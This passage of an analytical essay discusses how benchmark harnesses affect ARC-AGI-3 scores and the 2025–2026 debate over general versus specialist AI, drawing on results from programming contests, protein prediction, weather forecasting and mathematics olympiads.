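ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its models, which keep their hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories to fit the context window. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses, with different limits on how much it could reason.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
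|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and very little with the Provider Adapter. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the one that scored 62.7%. Astra could evidently work out the games, but with the Standard harness it kept losing part of what it had learned. A person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move would also do worse. The people who set the human baseline kept their memories, so the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison in this respect.

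A harness can also do more of the problem-solving itself. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a further game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. Much of the credit for the gain belongs to the people who found a strategy that suited some of the games. The Decoder reports that Chollet excludes harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every user of a model. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue".

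The Provider Adapter's features alone cannot account for Astra's result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how retaining reasoning and condensing histories tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives Sol's score on the Standard harness as 7.8%. If the tripling applied to the same games, Sol would score about 23%, far below Astra.

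The model and the harness each add more to the score when combined with the other, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. If we start from Sol on the Standard harness, changing the model first adds about 55 points, and then changing the harness adds 36. Changing the harness first adds about 16 points, and then changing the model adds about 75. In 2017 Chollet argued that much of human intelligence lies outside the brain, and these scores support a similar point about models. Comparisons between models need to use the same harness, but an assessment of what a system can do has to consider the model and harness together.

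With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could complete the games. In its paper introducing the games, it wrote that machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation" were well outside our reach. Astra has not shown that kind of innovation, but it adapts more efficiently than most people within these games. In its notes on one game, it recorded object positions and the effect of each control in a compact notation of its own.

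The action count covers only the test, but Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for prior knowledge and training. Astra's training included far more text than anyone could read, and a low action count does not show how much of its skill came from that training.

### Environments that the tests leave out

ARC-AGI-3's games are new, but the designers built them from assumptions that people share and kept only games that some people could solve. If they shuffled the cells of a game's screen in the same random way for every frame, like the pixels of the shuffled photographs described earlier, the game would keep its structure. But probably fewer than two people in ten would finish it, so the designers would have to change it or leave it out.

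The same filter excludes games with rules based on a cipher, and would exclude many others for which nobody has the right assumptions. The test contains only structures that people can find, so a perfect score cannot show whether a system adapts to every structured environment or only to those with such structures.

ARC Prize says that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Players can also restart a level, and some games let them undo a move, so a mistake wastes only a few actions. An agent that learns by trial and error could do very well in these games and still choose the wrong door in an environment where it must pick one of two and can never go back.

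Researchers could run a more direct test by redrawing the ARC-AGI-3 games as Dubey and colleagues redrew theirs, first hiding which things are objects and then making similar things look different. Both people and models would play every version. If Astra slowed down as much as the people did, its efficiency would depend on much the same assumptions as theirs. If it slowed down much less, that would be evidence of a broader ability to adapt, but only to the kinds of change tested.

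## 2022 to 2026: one general system or many specialists

In December 2025, eight years after Chollet's essay, Yann LeCun also said that general intelligence does not exist. LeCun had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told him publicly that he was wrong. Their argument led to the practical question of whether engineers should build one system for every task or a specialist for each.

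### LeCun and Hassabis

On The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode released on 15 December, LeCun argued that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems beyond them. He had said much the same in an earlier talk at Columbia University. According to Columbia Engineering, he also said in that talk that machines could reach human-level intelligence, so he objects to calling that level "general".

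LeCun's main example was chess. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he explained that people are bad at it because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from. But he said that brains and large AI models are both roughly Turing machines, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

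The 747 is better evidence than chess. Chess was bound to suit people because they designed it for people to play, whereas a 747 has to fly in air, whose behaviour nobody designed.

LeCun's point about imagination is only partly right, because people can describe many problems that they cannot solve, such as naming the objects in photographs with shuffled pixels or finding the key to a cipher. These tasks show that human ability has limits, but also that people can discover some of these limits and build machines that go beyond them. Fast Company (2025) reports another common objection, that a generalist need not be the best at everything, especially when compared with a calculator.

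The two men disagreed less about the AI systems of the time. According to Fortune (2026), both argued at Davos in January that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

### What a universal computer can learn

A person with the instructions, a pencil and enough paper can run any program, as a Turing machine can, so someone could play chess as well as Stockfish by working through its code by hand. But a person checking one position a minute would need 133 years to do what Stockfish's search did in one second in 2017. Hassabis allows for this with the words "enough time", but competitive chess games have time limits.

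The philosopher Kenny Easwaran noted in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a universal machine can imitate any other machine, but usually runs much more slowly than the original. If intelligence includes responding in time, he argued, the imitator may be much less intelligent.

The ability to run every program also does not help a learner find the right one. Two learners could both be universal computers even if one learned to speak in three years and the other never did.

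Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. A rough count supports this claim. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible pictures made of 100 black or white dots, so there are about 2 to the power of 10³⁰ ways to label every picture "yes" or "no". If a brain has 100 trillion connections and each stores 32 bits, it has at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ possible states, so it can represent only a tiny fraction of these labellings.

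But the same is true of every finite machine, so the count cannot show that people are more specialised than anything else. LeCun would need to show that people fail to learn a large share of the compressible labellings, and neither he nor Hassabis estimated that share.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues proposed replacing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the goal of AI research. They say a definition of the goal should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because no finite system can do well in all computable environments. They call definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because those abilities are not general. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues think nobody can assess whether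 a system meets this definition, because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

The charge of inconsistency depends on taking "general" to mean "unlimited", but people seldom use the word that way; a general hospital, for example, does not treat every disease.

Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. It does not need these skills from the start. They measure SAI by how quickly the system learns new skills.

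A system like this would be very close to what Hassabis calls general. SAI is stricter in one respect, because Hassabis's condition allows unlimited time. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition resembles Chollet's, which measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, but they object to Chollet calling it general and using people as the benchmark.

The one substantive difference is that their definition does not require a single copy of a system to do every job. If one copy learns to predict the shapes of proteins and a fresh copy learns to fold laundry, the system could satisfy the definition even though neither copy can do both. It would still fall short of a single assistant for everything. They prefer separate systems, and their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry.

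This also reveals a tension in their argument. Stockfish is an excellent specialist, but it can't adapt to anything, so it would score zero on their measure. Their case for specialisation is about finished systems, while SAI measures the process that produces them, which has to be broad.

Speed is also ambiguous, because AlphaZero learned chess in far fewer hours than any person but needed far more games. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks count as useful, although whether a system qualifies as SAI could depend on that.

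### Knowledge of a domain and concentration on it

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialists but accept Sutton's bitter lesson, which favours general methods. They distinguish how much engineers know about a domain from how narrowly a system concentrates on it. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but they still expect the system to do better if it works only on proteins.

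AlphaZero's designers gave it little knowledge of how to play chess, shogi or Go well, but they trained a separate copy for each game. Its success therefore supports general methods, but it doesn't show that one network can play all three games as well as three separate networks can.

Goldfeder and colleagues give several reasons for expecting separate systems to outperform a single general one. One is the no free lunch theorem, but that theorem gives specialists no advantage either. They restate it in terms of energy, arguing that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would be true if every task needed its own share, but a child who learns one method of addition can use it to add infinitely many pairs of numbers.

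Planning seems to give them a stronger argument. In the classical form of the problem, a list of yes-or-no facts describes the world, each action changes some of them, and the planner must find a series of actions that reaches a goal. With 50 facts there are more than a quadrillion possible states, and some puzzles of this size have no solution shorter than a quadrillion steps. A specialist can avoid such cases by handling only, for example, parcel deliveries that do not interfere with one another, but a general planner can use the same shortcut if it recognises this kind of problem. The argument therefore shows that no system can plan well everywhere, but not that useful kinds of planning need separate systems.

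### Negative transfer

Training on one task can also make a system worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. This can happen because the network has too little capacity for both tasks, or because the tasks require conflicting changes to its weights. If the tasks have enough in common, training on both can improve performance on each.

Pooling data from two tasks can help or hurt, depending on how much data each task has. Suppose two robot arms each need the right value for one setting, and the right values differ by 0.2. Each practice attempt measures an arm's right value with a typical error of 1. After ten attempts each, separate estimates have an expected squared error of 0.1. Averaging the measurements from both arms lowers the error to 0.06, because having twice as much data matters more than the small difference between the arms. After 1,000 attempts each, the separate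 estimates have an error of 0.001, while the pooled estimate still has an error of about 0.01, nearly all of it due to the difference between the arms. A larger system could avoid this extra error by also learning a correction for each arm.

The Open X-Embodiment project found a similar pattern in 2023, after many laboratories pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Where a laboratory had little data, a network trained on data from several robots did about 50% better, on average, than a network of the same design trained only on that laboratory's robot. Where a laboratory had a lot of data, pooling did not help a network of that size, but it did help a much larger one. In the first comparison, the network trained on several robots also had more data, because the experiment was testing the effect of sharing data.

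### Gato and its successors

In 2022, Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Gato in *A Generalist Agent*. Gato was a transformer that could play Atari games, chat, caption images and control a robot arm. They turned words, pixels and movements into a single stream of tokens and trained one set of weights on 604 tasks.

According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), Gato did worse than specialist agents on simulated control tasks and about as well as the best earlier model in robotics. Gato learned control mainly by imitating recordings of agents like these specialists, which made it hard to surpass them. On unfamiliar tasks, Gato usually did better than versions of itself trained for only one task. The exception was the Atari game Boxing, in which the specialised version won. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from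 sharing one framework across tasks.

Later agents gained more from sharing one network across tasks. *RoboCat* (2023) describes an agent that controlled several kinds of robot arm and learned new tasks through fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing network on a particular kind of data. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) took a model already trained on text and images and fine-tuned it for robotics, games and the use of computer screens. The resulting agent, GEA, succeeded in 83% of attempts to find and pick up objects in simulated rooms it had not seen before. It worked from images, yet outperformed a specialist that got the location of everything directly from the simulator. But GEA also had the earlier training on text and images, so the two systems differed in both their training data and the information they were given.

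### Experts inside one network

Many large models already contain a kind of specialisation. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many smaller networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where x is the layer's input for that token, the sum runs over the chosen experts, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Suppose the router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token and keeps the best two. A standard formula turns their scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The layer runs those two experts and leaves the others idle.

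This design is mainly meant to save computation. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra, for example, has 550 billion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Goldfeder and colleagues regard the design as an admission that a single network cannot share all its weights among all its tasks. But engineers do not normally assign the experts to subjects, because the router learns which experts to use as the rest of the model is trained. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious division of experts by topic and some signs of a division by grammar. The experts also share the model's attention layers, so they are more like parts of one system than like separate specialists in proteins and laundry.

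Fine-tuning a general model for one field is closer to what Goldfeder and colleagues have in mind. It also allows a fairer test, because researchers can compare the same model before and after fine-tuning.

### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives school students six programming problems worth 100 points each and allows up to 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two systems on the 2024 problems.

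OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving its general model o1 further training on programming. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs, and OpenAI's engineers designed a strategy for choosing which to submit. The strategy grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted programs for the hardest parts of each problem first. This specialisation raised the rating on the contest website Codeforces from o1's 1,673 to 1,807 with the extra training alone, and to 2,214 with the full strategy. At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points, whereas submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average.

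OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer model with no strategy made for the contest. It scored 395.64 with 50 submissions, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o1-ioi had needed 10,000 submissions per problem to pass that threshold, scoring 362.14. On Codeforces, o3 reached a rating of 2,724, high enough to beat a contestant with o1-ioi's rating about 95% of the time.

The two models were not tested under equal conditions, though the comparison is often cited as a defeat for specialists. OpenAI had given o3 more reinforcement learning and more recent data, and o1-ioi had competed live while o3 took the test afterwards. It counts in o3's favour that it wrote only 1,024 programs per problem and that OpenAI submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. The result shows that a better general model can outperform a specialised version of an older one, but not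 that specialising o3 would have been useless.

Part of o3's success came from a technique nobody had designed for it. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two outputs. This weakens an argument that Goldfeder and colleagues make against language models, because the argument does not account for errors that a model finds and corrects. They argue that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, then n tokens are all correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With one error in 10,000 tokens, an answer of 100,000 tokens would be free of errors only once in about 22,000 attempts.

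Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA made a more even comparison in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). They fine-tuned a small and a large Nemotron model on solutions that a general DeepSeek model had written for 22,000 contest problems, and also trained the small one with reinforcement learning. They then tested these and other models under the same conditions, with one attempt per problem. The others included the model from *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which was the same size as the small Nemotron but had trained for several fields.

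| Model | Training | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (small) | general | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (small) | several fields | 37.2% | 42.0% | 45.6% |
| Nano-CC (small) | contests | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (large) | general | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra-CC (large) | contests | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | general | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
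| GLM-5.2 | general | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

(ICPC is a contest for university teams, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of contest problems.)

Both Nemotron models did better after specialising in programming contests, and the small one improved greatly. Among the three small models, the one trained for contests came first on every test. But GLM-5.2, a general model without this training, beat all the contest models. Every model took the same tests, but the models differed in size, data and training computation. Specialising therefore helps a given model, but less than starting with a much better one. All three tests are programming contests, so they don't measure whether the fine-tuning made the models worse at anything else.

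Extra attempts can make up for less specialised training. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad with the general model gpt-oss-120b by generating many programs and choosing carefully among them. The model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* scored 439, just above the gold threshold, with up to 2,000 generated programs, and 508 with up to 5,000. Nano-CC scored 468 with at most 1,000 programs per problem and feedback from earlier submissions.

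Ficek and colleagues then built a version of Ultra-CC for the 2026 olympiad. It scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system had the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students, but the organisers did not supervise the run or count it officially. The result is impressive for a specialist that began as a general model, but comparing it with people does not show how well another general model would have done with the same search and feedback.

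### Chess, proteins, weather and mathematics

Chess is the best case for separate specialists. When the data-science company Kaggle held a chess tournament for general language models in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won, but it played far worse than the specialized chess engine Stockfish. The models had to choose their moves without an engine's help. A general model that is allowed to use other software can run Stockfish and play just as well. Goldfeder and colleagues, who recommend combining specialists into larger systems, could count that as a success for specialists, while Hassabis could credit the system that chose which specialist to use.

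Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, whose second version won a protein-structure prediction contest by a wide margin in 2020. Its competitors also worked only on proteins, so the result shows that AlphaFold was a better specialist but doesn't show how it would compare with a generalist. AlphaFold 3 covers DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins, and it did better than several tools made for a single combination of these molecules. Its breadth may not be the reason, since it also had newer methods and more varied data than those tools, but breadth evidently didn't hurt its performance much.

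Weather forecasting is similar. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast, which trained on decades of past weather, beat the leading conventional forecast, produced by an equally specialised physics program, on about 90% of measures. Microsoft's Aurora trained on a wider range of weather and climate data. After its developers fine-tuned it for tasks such as forecasting air pollution and ocean waves, it did better than existing systems on those tasks. Here too, the systems compared did not have equal data and computation. All of these systems are specialists compared with a language model, but the evidence from proteins and weather suggests that the best specialism can be broader than a single task.

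In mathematics, a more general system quickly replaced the specialists. In 2024 DeepMind entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two systems built for mathematics, in the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. They scored 28 out of 42, enough for silver. A year later a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the students' time limit of four and a half hours. The problems differed between the two years, and nobody has shown that the systems used equal amounts of computation. Google had also specialised Gemini slightly by giving it a collection of good solutions and some general advice about olympiad problems.

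### Whether AI systems are already general

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that existing language models have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, says they look for breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for real ability in each. They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, because no person has either, and they consider it irrelevant whether a system works like a brain.

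They describe three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, the second is expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best models have reached the first two, and that we would not require the third of a person.

This doesn't refute LeCun. As Easwaran noticed, Chen and his colleagues assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. They conclude that language models are general if people are, and LeCun could accept that while denying that people are general.

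They disagree more directly with Goldfeder and colleagues about learning speed. They answer the objection that language models need far more data than children do by arguing that someone who takes ten years to master chess plays as well as someone who takes one. They think slow learning does not count against intelligence once the skill is acquired, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues, like Chollet, consider learning speed the most important part of intelligence. The chess example is persuasive only if the game never changes, because a player who needs ten years to master it would remain a beginner if the rules changed every year.

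Other commenters on Daily Nous questioned the paper's reliance on behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any written test without being intelligent. Daniel Story noted that the paper defines general intelligence by the cognitive tasks people can do, and later treats a requirement for bodily skills as a bias in favour of humans.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that the question has a yes-or-no answer. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of both. Because there are a great many goals and environments, and no natural way to weight them, any single score for intelligence is arbitrary. They expect AI to remain "strange", far better than people at some tasks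 and worse at others that people find easy. Mistaking a strawberry for a poodle doesn't make an image classifier unintelligent, just as being fooled by optical illusions doesn't make people unintelligent. A high score on an IQ test is also weak evidence of a model's other abilities.

The programming results show that their point about weights can apply even within a narrow field. Nano-CC did better than the general Nemotron-3-Ultra on the IOI problems and worse on the other two tests. If all three tests count equally, Ultra averages 57.4% and Nano-CC 57.0%. If the IOI counts for half, Nano-CC is ahead, 54.9% to 54.4%.

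But some comparisons do not depend on how the tests are weighted. GLM-5.2 did better than Ultra-CC on all three tests, so it ranks higher under any weighting. Similarly, one system could be more general than another without an agreed scale if it did at least as well at every task and better at some. By this standard, neither people nor language models are more general, since each can do things the other can't.
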